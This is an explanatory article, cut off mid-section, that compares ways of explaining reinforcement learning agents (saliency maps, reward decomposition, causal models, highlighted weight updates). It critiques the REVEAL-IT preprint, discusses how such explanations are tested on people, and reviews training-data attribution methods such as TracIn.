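# Do highlighted weight updates help people understand a reinforcement learning agent? A comparison with saliency maps, reward decomposition and causal models

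## What is explained, and what counts as understanding

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Atari games, Go and StarCraft II, to control robots, and to fit the answers of large language models to people's preferences. Most such programs now contain a neural network, a large mathematical function whose inner workings people can't read directly. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to show people why a trained program acts as it does. Its methods show different things: the part of a game screen that influences a move, the rewards the program predicts, the causes that link a move to its outcome, or the connections in the network that changed during training. Finding out whether these displays help people understand the program requires experiments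 with people, and the results depend a good deal on what the experimenter counts as understanding.

### How an agent learns

The agent is the program, and its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game, a simulated house or a road. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes how they interact in a loop. The environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The reward is a number that scores the immediate result. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and training aims to find the policy that collects the most reward over a whole run. An agent with a good policy will sometimes pass up a reward now for a larger one later, which is one reason single moves can look odd to someone watching.

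*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes a small grid game that is a useful example. Villagers farm, skeletons try to kill everyone, and soldiers protect the villagers. The agent controls one soldier, which can step north, south, east or west, or attack. In the paper's scene, the soldier steps north to shield a villager from a skeleton instead of attacking the skeleton nearest to the soldier. The state is a map of everyone's position. Suppose the designers reward the agent with points for a living villager and for a dead skeleton, and take points away when the soldier gets hurt.

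Many agents choose by means of Q-values. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent predicts for taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay. In Q-learning, a classic method, the agent starts with poor guesses and corrects them after every move. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule:

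Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much of the error each update corrects. In an example with invented numbers, the agent predicted 6 points for the soldier's step north. The step earned nothing, but the best action in the new state has a Q-value of 10, so with γ = 0.9 the corrected estimate is 9. This is 3 points above the prediction, so with α = 0.1 the Q-value rises from 6 to 6.3.

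A table of Q-values works for a tiny map. It fails for a video game, which has more possible screens than any computer could list, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes in the state and puts out a Q-value for each action. Its output depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers on the connections between its units, and training now has to nudge those weights where it could once overwrite a single entry. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the error that training tries to shrink. For a single move it is

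L(θ) = (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

where θ stands for all the weights and y for the corrected estimate, the 9 in the example. In its plainest form, one training step is then

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list with one number per weight, the rate at which the error would grow if that weight increased slightly. Because of the minus sign, the step moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. With y fixed, each weight changes by 2α(y − Q) times the sensitivity of the Q-value to that weight. A large weight update can therefore mean that the prediction was badly off, that the output depends heavily on that weight, or both. Since the agent uses the same weights in every state, a step that corrects the value of going north in this scene can also change what the soldier does elsewhere on the map.

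Some networks output the probability of each action directly. They learn by a similar step, which makes an action more likely the more reward the agent can expect from it.

### Four questions about one decision

Someone who watches the soldier walk away from the nearest skeleton might ask what changed in the network when it learned to do that. A weight-update explanation compares the weights before and after a stretch of training and highlights the ones that changed. *REVEAL-IT* (2024), the best-known system of this kind, draws the updates as a graph and highlights part of it. The viewer might instead ask which parts of the input matter. A saliency map is a picture of the input that marks the parts that most affect the agent's output. One common way to make it is to alter the picture patch by patch and measure how much the output changes.

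Viewers might ask about the agent's motives, which here means asking which rewards it expects. Reward decomposition splits the reward into named types and trains a separate Q-value for each, and these add up to the overall Q-value. Reward bars chart these values, with one bar per reward type for each action. Finally, viewers might ask what would have happened if the soldier had attacked. A causal model is a graph with equations that describe how actions and variables bring about outcomes. To answer the question, one changes the action and works through the equations.

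For the soldier's step north, the four displays might look like this (all details invented):

| Explanation | What the viewer would see |
|---|---|
| Weight updates | A drawing of the network with forty connections lit up, the ones that changed most while the soldier learned to guard villagers |
| Saliency map | The game map with bright patches over the villager and the skeleton that threatens it, and almost nothing over the nearest skeleton |
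| Reward bars | North: villager +8, skeletons +1, injury −2. Attack: villager +1, skeletons +5, injury −1 |
| Causal model | "Going north blocks the skeleton's path, which keeps the villager alive. After an attack, the skeleton would have reached the villager." |

The first difficulty for any explanation that highlights weight updates is that the viewer can't relate the highlighted connections to the game until somebody finds out what they do. The viewer already knows villagers, skeletons and injuries from the game, but not what a set of forty connections represents.

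Surveys of the field commonly draw two further distinctions, both of which Saulières reviews. One is between post-hoc and built-in (usually called "intrinsic") explanations. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, without changing the agent's design. A built-in explanation comes from a policy that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Saliency maps of an ordinary trained network are post-hoc. Reward decomposition is closer to built-in, because the designers must name the reward types and train the separate Q-values before there is anything to chart, though the network behind each bar is still opaque. Weight updates fit neither label well. The agent can keep its usual design, but somebody has to save the weights during training, and a user who receives only the finished agent cannot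 recover those earlier weights.

The other distinction is between local explanations, which cover one decision, and global explanations, which cover the whole policy. The reward bars for the step north, for example, don't show what the soldier does when every villager is safe. A strategy summary is meant to show how the agent behaves overall, using a short selection of clips or states. Saulières counted 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence of moves. Weight updates are global, because the same forty connections would light up whichever move the viewer asked about, so their row in the table fits only loosely.

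### Faithful, helpful to a person, useful for training

An explanation can be faithful, meaning that it matches what determines the agent's behaviour. It can also help a person understand the agent, or help an engineer train a better one. Papers in the field offer evidence of all three, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Researchers usually check faithfulness without any human participants. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard procedure: remove the parts of the input, or the moments of the game, that the explanation marks as critical, and measure how far the agent's score falls. Removing the parts it marks as unimportant should make little difference. The test for better training needs no human reader either. In several systems that Cheng and colleagues review, software finds the critical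 moments of a game, resets the game to those moments and trains the agent further from there. If the score improves, that counts in the explanation's favour. (The trick has a cost. An agent that always restarts from the same few moments tends to overfit, that is, to do well there and poorly elsewhere, so later work mixes in ordinary starting points.)

An explanation can succeed in one of these ways and fail in the others. A printout of every weight in the soldier's network, with the wiring diagram, would be perfectly faithful, since a patient reader with a calculator could work out every move from it. But hardly anyone would understand the soldier better, and the printout would not improve the soldier.

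Suppose a spectator watches for an hour and writes that the soldier always goes to the villager in most danger, when the network is actually responding to a bridge beside which threatened villagers happened to stand during training. The claim is wrong, but it will help readers predict most moves correctly as long as the villagers stay near the bridge. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, cautions against substituting such ad-hoc rationalizations for explanations.

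Software might also flag moments as critical almost at random. Restarting training from those moments could still improve the agent, because it would practise in more varied situations, even though the flags would be unfaithful and useless to a reader. A rise in the agent's score is therefore weak evidence that anyone understands the agent.

### Tests of understanding

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so studies with people use indirect measures. The most open-ended is to ask participants to describe in their own words how the agent works. Researchers then score this description, called the participant's mental model, against what they know about the agent. This reveals misunderstandings that researchers would not think to include in a multiple-choice question, but the scoring takes judgement, and some people understand the agent well but describe it badly.

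A prediction task is easier to score. The participant sees a state and predicts the agent's next action. Gyevnar and Towers define the task formally as whether a person, given a state s and an explanation of the policy π for that state, can pick π(s) from the list of possible actions. They also list weaknesses. The right answer may be easy to guess. With the soldier's five actions, blind guessing succeeds one time in five, and if the agent does what any sensible player would do, participants can score well by asking what they would do themselves. An explanation that mentions the next action gives the answer away. A run may also last thousands of moves, and someone who can predict the next one may still not know what the agent is trying to achieve. Variants of the task ask for the agent's goal, or for the change to the scene that would alter its choice. Moving the villager three tiles closer,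 for example, would change the soldier's choice because the soldier would then have time to attack the nearest skeleton first.

Other tests are closer to decisions people face in practice. A study can ask participants which of two agents performs better and score their answers against the agents' average reward. Researchers can also train an agent with a known defect, such as a soldier that neglects any villager behind a tree, and ask participants to find the defect. Participants may succeed at either task just by watching the agents play, so the study needs a comparison group that sees the play but no explanation.

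The easiest test is to ask people to rate their own understanding, typically on a numbered scale. These ratings record people's opinions of how well they understand, and Gyevnar and Towers argue that they are not enough on their own. Confidence ratings are still worth collecting if researchers check them against accuracy, a point that *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) also makes.

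The terms "subjective" and "objective" can mislead. Qing and colleagues class prediction tasks as "subjective" assessment because the data come from people, while Gyevnar and Towers call the same tasks "objective" because they record what people do rather than what they think of the explanation. The choice of participants also matters, because an explanation that helps a developer find bugs may not help a member of the public decide when to trust the agent.

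### How often researchers run such tests on people

Most papers in the field report no test with people. In a survey of work up to 2024, Saulières found 238 papers directly within explainable reinforcement learning. Of these, 55 (23 per cent) included a user study, and 55, not necessarily the same ones, compared their explanations with those of another method from the field. The 2022 survey found user studies in nearly the same share of papers (12 of 49), although the two surveys chose their papers differently and some may appear in both.

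*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure for explainable AI as a whole. Of the 18,254 papers on the subject it found in a large database, 128, or 0.7 per cent, tested their explanations on people. Much of the gap between 0.7 and 23 per cent probably comes from the method of counting. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user experiment" or "human evaluation", so they counted a paper as having no human study if it didn't mention one there. Their figure is best treated as a minimum, though they note that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7 per cent.

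These counts also include weak user studies. Of the 128 papers with a user study, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many, according to Suh and colleagues, asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Saulières's count of 55 also includes user studies of any design, so fewer than 55 reinforcement learning papers may well have checked whether people could predict what an agent would do or find its faults.

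## REVEAL-IT: weight updates highlighted in a household-task agent

Ao, Khan, Aziz and Salim, of the University of New South Wales and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, built REVEAL-IT to show how an agent's network changes as the agent learns household chores. The agent works in ALFWorld, which simulates the rooms of a house and the objects in them. A chore such as heating an apple is divided into subtasks like "open microwave 1" and "take apple 1 from microwave 1". For each subtask, REVEAL-IT draws the network and highlights the weight updates that seem to have mattered most. It also uses the record of updates to choose which subtasks the agent practises next, and most of the reported numbers concern this second use.

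*REVEAL-IT* is a preprint that its four researchers last revised in October 2024. It seems to have no journal or conference version, follow-up or public reviews, so readers have only the team's own account of the results. UNSW's *Select Publications* list for Ao did not include it in January 2026, though it did include two earlier conference papers on training agents through sequences of subtasks.

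### The case for explaining an agent by its training

Ao and colleagues compare the agent to a student taking a test. Someone who knows how the student learned and which skills the student mastered can often explain the result without going through every answer. They argue that an agent also needs certain abilities to complete a chore, and that its training history should show whether it acquired them.

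REVEAL-IT argues that other explanation methods are inadequate. Explanations of single actions cover too little, since a chore in ALFWorld can take a human expert more than 30 steps and an agent may need hundreds. Plots of the value the agent predicts for each position are easy to read on a flat map but impractical in a three-dimensional house. Causal models require somebody to specify what causes what, which is slow and error-prone in a house full of movable objects. The action influence models built for StarCraft II, for example, start from a hand-drawn graph. It also argues that saliency maps can't answer questions about causes because they rest on correlations.

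The point about long chores is good, and few of the other methods handle them well. The complaint about correlation is weaker, because altering the input to make a saliency map is a small experiment on the agent. REVEAL-IT records which weights changed and which parts of the network were active, and relates both to the agent's reward. It never reverses a highlighted update to see whether the agent loses the skill, so its own evidence is correlational.

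The comparison with a student is also weaker than it seems. Teachers describe practice by topic, such as fractions or long division. For the household agent, the equivalent is a list of the subtasks it practised and how much each one helped. Weight updates are more like changes in the student's brain, and they have no labels, just like the soldier's forty connections.

### From practice to a prediction of progress

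ALFWorld has six types of chore: placing an object, cleaning and placing one, heating and placing one, cooling and placing one, placing two objects, and examining an object under a light. An agent that attempts whole chores from the start rarely succeeds, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. It can start with easier subtasks, such as finding an apple, but somebody has to decide which ones it should practise and when, because practising a subtask stops being useful once the agent can do it.

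REVEAL-IT starts by choosing subtasks at random. The agent tries them, stores what happened and updates its policy with an ordinary learning algorithm. The policy has an actor-critic design. The actor network chooses the actions, and the critic network estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The drawings show only the actor because the critic plays no part in decisions after training.

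After an update, the system compares the actor's weights with their earlier values and records the size of each change:

|new weight − old weight|

The vertical bars remove the sign, so the system records both a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 as 0.4, although the two changes push the output in opposite directions. The system stores these sizes as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node is a unit of the actor, and each edge is a connection between two units.

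The system also tests the agent at regular intervals and measures its learning progress on the subtask:

P = R(task, new policy) − R(task, old policy)

R is the reward a policy earns on the task. In an invented example, if the agent's average reward on "open microwave 1" rose from 0.2 to 0.5 over a stretch of practice, P would be 0.3. A P near zero can mean that the agent has already mastered the subtask or that the subtask is still too hard.

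A second neural network, the predictor, then learns to estimate P from the graph of weight changes. Training reduces the squared difference between its estimate and the measured P. The predictor never receives the agent's observations, so any information it has about microwaves or apples comes from the weight changes. From the second round on, REVEAL-IT draws subtasks according to the predicted progress. The predictor is unreliable at first because it has seen few examples, so Ao and colleagues gradually increase its influence on the choice. They concede that stable joint training is hard to guarantee in theory, since each network affects the data the other learns from.

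### How the predictor reads a graph

The predictor is a graph neural network, a type of network that takes a graph as its input. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describe it, which here are the sizes of the changes to the weights attached to that unit. The network then updates the list in rounds. In each round it computes a message for every pair of connected nodes, combines the messages that arrive at a node, and uses the result to revise that node's list:

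m_ij = MESSAGE(h_i, h_j, r_ij)

m_i = AGGREGATE(m_ij, over all neighbours j)

new h_i = UPDATE(m_i, h_i)

Here h_i is the list for node i, and r_ij describes the relation between nodes i and j. In a simple case, each list holds a single number. A node has the value 1, and its two neighbours have the values 2 and 5, with changes of 0.1 and 0.4 on the connecting edges. One possible rule multiplies each neighbour's value by the change on its edge and adds the results, which gives 0.2 + 2 = 2.2. Adding the node's own value gives 3.2. In a real graph network, training sets the weights in these functions.

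After one round, a node's list reflects its direct neighbours, and after two rounds it also reflects their neighbours. The final list is the node's embedding. The predictor uses the embeddings to estimate P, and the explainer uses them to select which edges to highlight.

### Which updates the explainer keeps

The actor has four layers of 64 nodes, so there are 12,288 connections between its layers alone, and most of them change at least a little in every update. A drawing of all of them would be a solid block of ink. The explainer therefore divides the full graph G_O into a part to show, G_X, and a remainder:

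G_O = G_X + ΔG

It looks for a small G_X from which the predictor would still make the same prediction. REVEAL-IT does this with the loss function of PGExplainer, a method that *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced for graph networks in general. PGExplainer maximises the mutual information between the prediction Y and the part of the graph it keeps:

MI(Y, G_X) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_X)

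H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the prediction's uncertainty before the predictor sees any of the graph, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when it receives only G_X. The explainer can't change the first term, so it minimizes the second. An edge belongs in G_X if removing it would change the prediction a lot.

Trying every possible selection is out of the question, since a graph with just 100 edges already has about 10³⁰ of them. PGExplainer gets round this by treating each edge as a separate random draw that is either in or out, and then replacing "in or out" with a number between 0 and 1, which gradient methods can adjust. A small neural network reads the embeddings of the two nodes at the ends of an edge and produces a score ω for that edge. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the formula that turns the score into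 an edge weight:

e = σ( (ω + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ )

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is the temperature. With ω = 2, τ = 1 and u = 0.5, the logarithms cancel and the edge gets a weight of 0.88. Drawing u = 0.1 instead lowers the weight to 0.45. With ω = −2 and u = 0.5, the weight is 0.12. The random draws vary the small network's selections during training, and lowering τ pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, so that each edge is more clearly left out or selected.

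The first part of the loss grows as the reduced graph's prediction departs from the full graph's, and the second grows with the number of edges kept. Without the second part, the explainer could keep every edge. After training, REVEAL-IT discards edges below a threshold and keeps the largest connected piece. It uses the highest threshold that leaves a piece of a set minimum size.

An older method, GNNExplainer, has the same objective but learns a new set of masks, which are numbers that multiply the edges and node descriptions, for every prediction it explains (*A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, 2021). PGExplainer learns a general rule and applies it to new graphs without retraining, which makes it much faster to use (*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, 2022). Speed matters here because an agent in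 training produces new graphs all the time.

At best, this objective makes the highlighted edges faithful to the predictor. They show the weight changes that the predictor uses to estimate progress, which may not be the changes that improved the agent. Suppose the first layer changes a lot early in training and hardly at all later, and the agent also makes most of its progress early. The predictor could then estimate P fairly well from the first layer's changes, because they indicate how far training has gone. The explainer would faithfully highlight the first layer, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the agent's new skill was located there.

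PGExplainer selects edges but leaves the node descriptions unchanged, and in REVEAL-IT those descriptions contain the sizes of the weight changes. If they stay in place when an edge is dropped, the predictor still has access to the size of the "removed" update through the nodes at either end, so an unchanged prediction would not prove that the update was unimportant.

### What the viewer sees

The main figure in *REVEAL-IT* shows a chore as a row of subtasks, with a row of network drawings below for each subtask. The first three drawings show successive stages of training, with blue circles for nodes and lines for weight updates, thicker for larger updates. The last drawing marks in red the nodes that were active when the researchers tested the agent. Boxes mark the parts of the network that several subtasks share. The drawings include only the 8 connected nodes with the largest changes,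 out of 256, to keep the figure readable.

A node in the actor's first or third layer is "active" if its output is not zero. Those layers use the ReLU function, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Ao and colleagues conclude from the figure that, as training goes on, the nodes with large updates increasingly coincide with the nodes that are active at test time. They take this as a sign that the explainer has learned the connection between training and performance. They also conclude that subtasks which need similar abilities share parts of the network. They suggest that "open microwave 1" and "take apple 1 from microwave 1" overlap because the agent has to know where the microwave is in both cases, though the second also requires it to identify and locate the apple. "Put apple 1 on sinkbasin 1" shares some nodes with the subtask before it, and both involve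 the apple.

This may be right, but the overlap could have other causes. The agent opens the microwave and then takes out the apple while standing in nearly the same spot and looking at nearly the same scene. Similar inputs tend to activate similar nodes, regardless of what those nodes contribute to the decision. Some nodes may also be active in almost every situation, so any two subtasks would share them. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by switching off the shared nodes. If they encode the microwave's location, the agent should start to fail at microwave subtasks but perform as before at the sink. The paper doesn't report an experiment of this kind.

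In an appendix, Ao and colleagues explain that researchers seldom draw the networks of reinforcement learning agents because nobody knows which part of a policy corresponds to which ability. They say that REVEAL-IT confirms such a correspondence for the first time, and they base this claim on one figure, the one with the microwave and the apple.

### A large update that changes no action

In the drawings, thicker lines mark larger weight updates, and the eight nodes are also chosen by update size. A larger update doesn't always make more difference to the agent, as a policy with just two weights can show, but viewers will naturally assume that it does.

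The policy receives a state x made up of two numbers and has the weights w = (1, 0.1). It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and picks action A if the total is positive and action B otherwise. Training then adds 2 to the first weight and subtracts 0.2 from the second, so the new weights are (3, −0.1). The agent only ever meets three states:

| State | Total before | With the large change only | With the small change only | With both changes |
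|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 → A | 3 → A | 1 → A | 3 → A |
| (1, 1) | 1.1 → A | 3.1 → A | 0.9 → A | 2.9 → A |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 → A | 0.1 → A | −0.1 → B | −0.1 → B |

The large change alters no action in any of the three states. The small one flips the third state from A to B, and so accounts for the whole difference in behaviour. A drawing that scales its lines by size would make the first line ten times as thick as the second, and a drawing with room for only one line would leave out the one that mattered. (The size of a gradient can mislead in a similar way.)

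The large change could still affect what the agent does. If the policy picked its actions at random, with A more likely the higher the total, the large change would make A more likely in the first two states. It would also flip the action in some other states, such as (−0.05, 1), where the large change alone moves the total from 0.05 to −0.05. To know what an update did, one therefore has to know which states the agent meets and how close its decision was in each, and the drawing doesn't show either.

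REVEAL-IT's explainer considers more than the size of a change, so it could in principle learn that small changes to the second weight go with progress and highlight those. Whether it does depends on the training data. Suppose the right actions in the three states are A, A and B, worth one point each. The small change alone raises the agent's reward from 2 to 3, so P is 1. But if the two weights always change together, with the first change ten times the second, then either change predicts P equally well, and the explainer can keep the first and drop the second without making the prediction worse. Weights in a real network often change together, because each training step updates all of them from the same error.

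### The scores

On ALFWorld, the main measure is the share of trials in which the agent completes the chore. Ao and colleagues compare REVEAL-IT with PPO alone, a standard learning algorithm, and with several models from 2023 that take in both images and text. InstructBLIP did best of those models. The human success rate comes from earlier work.

| Agent | Share of chores completed |
|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.04 |
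| InstructBLIP | 0.22 |
| REVEAL-IT | 0.80 |
| REVEAL-IT with GNNExplainer as its explainer | 0.64 |
| REVEAL-IT with another alternative explainer | 0.52 |
| Humans | 0.91 |

REVEAL-IT's success rate ranges from 0.66 for placing an object to 0.90 for cleaning and placing one. PPO alone does not exceed 0.07 on any type of task. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the table reports no spread over repeated runs.

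The choice of subtasks changed in a sensible order as the agent learned. "Put" was the most common verb in the initial random draw. Then "look", "pick" and "find" became more frequent, as one would expect, since an agent must find an object before using it. Later their share fell, and subtasks with verbs such as "clean", "heat" and "examine" took up more of the practice. Ao and colleagues present this as evidence that the system follows the agent's learning. The chart of verbs may also be the most readable explanation in the paper, because a reader who knows nothing about the network can still see that the agent spent the middle of its training learning to find things.

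The second set of experiments uses six control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. The agent has to do things such as make a simulated body walk, hop or swim, or keep a pole upright. The researchers added REVEAL-IT to the learning algorithms PPO, A2C and PG. The versions with REVEAL-IT trained for 10 per cent fewer steps with PPO and PG, and 20 per cent fewer with A2C.

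Of the 18 scores, 11 improved and 7 got worse. A fair coin tossed 18 times would land heads at least 11 times about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is not strong evidence of better scores. But the agents had less practice, so even matching the original scores would have been a gain in efficiency. The results varied considerably by task. Scores on HalfCheetah and Walker, two running and walking tasks, improved with all three algorithms, by as much as 23 per cent, while the score on Swimmer fell by 30 per cent with A2C. *REVEAL-IT* describes the table as clear evidence that agents learn more easily in several environments, which is a fair description of the HalfCheetah and Walker results but overstates the others.

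### Where the improvement comes from

The paper treats the higher scores as support for the explanations, but no step of the published algorithm uses the explanations to train the agent. The predictor estimates how much progress each subtask brings, and the system uses those estimates to choose the next round of subtasks. The explainer only identifies which edges the predictor relied on. If that is the full procedure, the agent would learn just as well without the explainer and its drawings.

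But if the explainer had no influence on training, replacing it should make no difference, yet success fell from 0.80 to 0.64 and 0.52 with other explainers. The explainer and the predictor may share parts that train together, so that changing one alters the other. Or the runs may vary a lot, which single figures can't rule out. Even if PGExplainer does produce a better agent, it does so by giving the software a better signal for choosing subtasks.

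Two further comparisons, neither of them in the ALFWorld table, would show how much the weight updates contribute. The first would train PPO on the same subtasks in random order, since much of the rise from 0.04 may come from practising small steps before whole chores. The second would choose subtasks by the measured progress P itself. The system already has to measure P to train the predictor, so it could use those measurements directly, without the graph of weights or the graph network. Until somebody runs these comparisons, the simplest reading is that a well-chosen sequence of subtasks helps an agent learn.

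Ao and colleagues offer one check of the explanations themselves. They measure how many of the nodes the explainer highlights are also active when the agent succeeds at a task, and treat a high overlap as a sign that the explainer has found the parts of the policy behind the agent's abilities. But they also use the active nodes as the correct answers when they train the explainer. A high overlap therefore shows that the explainer learned to pick out active nodes, but doesn't show that those nodes produce the agent's abilities. A node can be active and have almost no effect on the choice of action, for example because the weights leading out of it are close to zero. The overlap should also be compared with chance. If half the nodes are active in a typical state, highlighting nodes at random would give an overlap of about 50 per cent.

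In the same check, the researchers also tried an explainer trained beforehand on other sequences of subtasks in the same environment. It did worse than one trained alongside the agent. They suggest that learning has different requirements for different tasks, and that the earlier training may have biased the explainer. A user could probably not reuse an explainer from one training run on the next agent, and would need to train a new one and save the agent's weights from the start.

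None of these experiments involved human participants. The paper also does not compare the drawings with saliency maps or reward decomposition on any measure, so it leaves its criticism of saliency maps untested. Ao and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether REVEAL-IT could express what it extracts from the policy in natural language. For now, viewers have to put the drawings into words themselves, and the only published example, the microwave and the apple, comes from the people who built the system and knew what each subtask required. A study could start by showing one group of participants the network drawings and another the chart of verbs, then asking both groups which chores the half-trained agent can already do.

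## Whether updates reveal the behaviour they taught

REVEAL-IT is based on the assumption that highlighting the right weight updates shows what the agent learned. Ao and colleagues did not test this, but other researchers have tested versions of it on other agents and on language models. Some start from a behaviour and look for the training records whose updates produced it, which is called training-data attribution. Others start from the difference between two sets of weights and try to work out how the behaviour changed. All of these experiments concern faithfulness, and none measured whether people understood the model better, though a few other studies have shown people the training runs behind a decision.

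### Direction as well as size

A record's influence on a behaviour depends on how far its update moved the weights and whether it moved them in a direction that affects that behaviour. TracIn, a 2020 method, combines both in one score. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive the score as follows.

Let f(θ) be a measure that falls as the behaviour gets stronger, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the soldier steps north in a given scene. Let ℓ(θ, z) be the training loss on record z. A training step on that record moves the weights by −α ∇ℓ(θ, z), to θ_new. For a small step, the change in f is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights:

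f(θ) − f(θ_new) ≈ ∇f(θ) · (θ − θ_new) = α ∇f(θ) · ∇ℓ(θ, z)

The dot means that one multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Training may use a record several times, so TracIn adds the contributions of all the steps j that used it:

TracIn(z) = Σ α_j ∇f(θ_j) · ∇ℓ(θ_j, z)

With f defined this way, a positive score means that the record's updates strengthened the behaviour, and a negative score means that they weakened it. (Some papers use the opposite sign.)

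An invented policy with two weights shows how this differs from ranking updates by size. Its ∇f is (2, 0), so only the first weight currently affects the behaviour, and α is 0.1.

| Record | Gradient of its loss | Length of its update | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 10) | 1.0 | 0.1 × (2×0 + 0×10) = 0 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | 0.11 | 0.1 × (2×1 + 0×0.5) = 0.2 |
| C | (−3, 4) | 0.5 | 0.1 × (2×(−3) + 0×4) = −0.6 |

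Record A produces by far the largest update, but that update is at right angles to the behaviour's gradient, so it scores zero. A drawing that ranks updates by size would put A first, much as it would have emphasised the large change in the linear-policy example that altered no action.

The zero for record A is reliable only for small steps. Suppose f is 2w₁ + 0.3w₂² and w₂ is currently 0. The gradient is (2, 0), as in the table, but record A's update moves w₂ to −1 and raises f by 0.3, a bigger change than B's. TracIn leaves out this change because it uses a linear approximation of f around the current weights.

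### When the agent collects its own data

TracIn also assumes that the rest of the training data would have been the same without the record. This holds for a model trained on a fixed set of photographs, but a reinforcement learning agent collects its data by acting, so each update changes what it does next and the data it then learns from. If one early success draws the soldier to the bridge, thousands of later records will come from the bridge. Removing the early record would remove one update and might also change all those later records. Gradients can't directly capture this second effect because the agent samples its actions at random, and Hu and colleagues warn that the errors from ignoring it may compound exponentially over training.

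Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by looking at one round of training at a time. PPO, the algorithm they study, alternates between collecting records of play with the current policy and updating the policy on those records. The data are fixed within a round, so a TracIn score makes sense. Each record holds a state, the action taken, the reward and an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better it was than what the agent usually achieves from that state. Hu and colleagues score records against two measures: the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state, and a stand-in for the agent's total reward, which rises when the policy favours actions with a positive advantage.

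Hu and colleagues tried this in six environments, from a small grid world to a two-legged walking robot. In a driving simulation, they traced how the agent learned to slow down when close behind another car. Early in training, the highest-scoring records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records came mostly from moments when the agent was close behind a car, which suggests that it had begun to connect the action with the situation. Near the end, the scores shrank and became mostly noise. A viewer could recognise the situations in these records, which is an improvement on a drawing of weights. But Hu and colleagues do not report testing whether the agent would have learned the habit without those records.

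The researchers did run such a test for total reward. They deleted the records with negative scores from a single round and retrained the agent on the rest from the same starting weights. The retrained agent usually did better. Many of the most harmful records had misleading advantage estimates. In one grid world, for example, the estimate was positive even though the agent had moved away from the goal. When the researchers filtered every round this way, agents needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Deleting a similar share of records at random made the agents worse.

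The scores are therefore informative about which records help an agent perform. They are much less informative about where a particular habit came from. Hu and colleagues concede that a score has no clear counterfactual interpretation, so it doesn't show how the agent would have turned out without the record.

Rege (2026) points out in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that this question can mean two things. A replay removes the record's effect but keeps all the later data as they were, whereas an intervention lets the altered agent go on to collect new data. Suppose the soldier gets hurt on the northern path early in training, then tries the southern path and meets the villagers it learns to guard. In a replay without the injury, the soldier still trains on the southern records and learns to guard villagers. It may even do slightly better because it no longer avoids the north, so the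 injury looks harmful. In an intervention, the soldier may keep going north and never meet the villagers, which would make the injury one of the most useful things that happened to it.

Rege proves that such reversals can occur even in a very small problem, where a learner chooses twice between two slot-machine arms. More information about replays doesn't solve this in general. A researcher could know the probability of every possible continuation and how the learner would respond to each, and still not know how those probabilities would shift once the learner changed.

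The effect of the intervention is easier to estimate when the learner affects its future data only through its actions, as in most games. Here, the skeletons respond to the soldier's moves and not to its weights. If researchers also know the policy and the update rule, they can use recorded data, counting each continuation more or less according to how likely the altered agent was to produce it, relative to the original. If the altered soldier takes a recorded action with probability 0.3 where the original took it with probability 0.6, the continuation counts half as much, and a second such action reduces that to a quarter. This method requires the original agent to have had some chance of producing every continuation that the altered agent might produce. Over thousands of moves, these ratios, multiplied together, would probably vary so much that a few runs would dominate the estimate.

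Replay can also be an adequate substitute for intervention. Rege shows that the gap between the two shrinks with the square of the learning rate when the learning rate is small and the policy never becomes nearly certain of any action. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't establish whether ordinary training runs meet those conditions.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, bring some evidence on that point. Four of the six researchers also worked on *A Snapshot of Influence*. Their target is the final value of f without the record minus its value with the record, where the altered agent collects new data after the omission. Retraining for every record would cost too much, so the method estimates how the small difference that the omission makes to the weights, Δ, develops over later training:

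new Δ = A Δ + B Δ₀

A describes how each later training step enlarges or shrinks the difference in the weights. Liu and colleagues call this the optimization effect. B describes the sampling effect, in which the altered policy collects different data. How much the data differ depends on Δ₀, the difference in the weights when the current round began. B has no effect in the round where the omission happens, because the agent has already collected that round's data.

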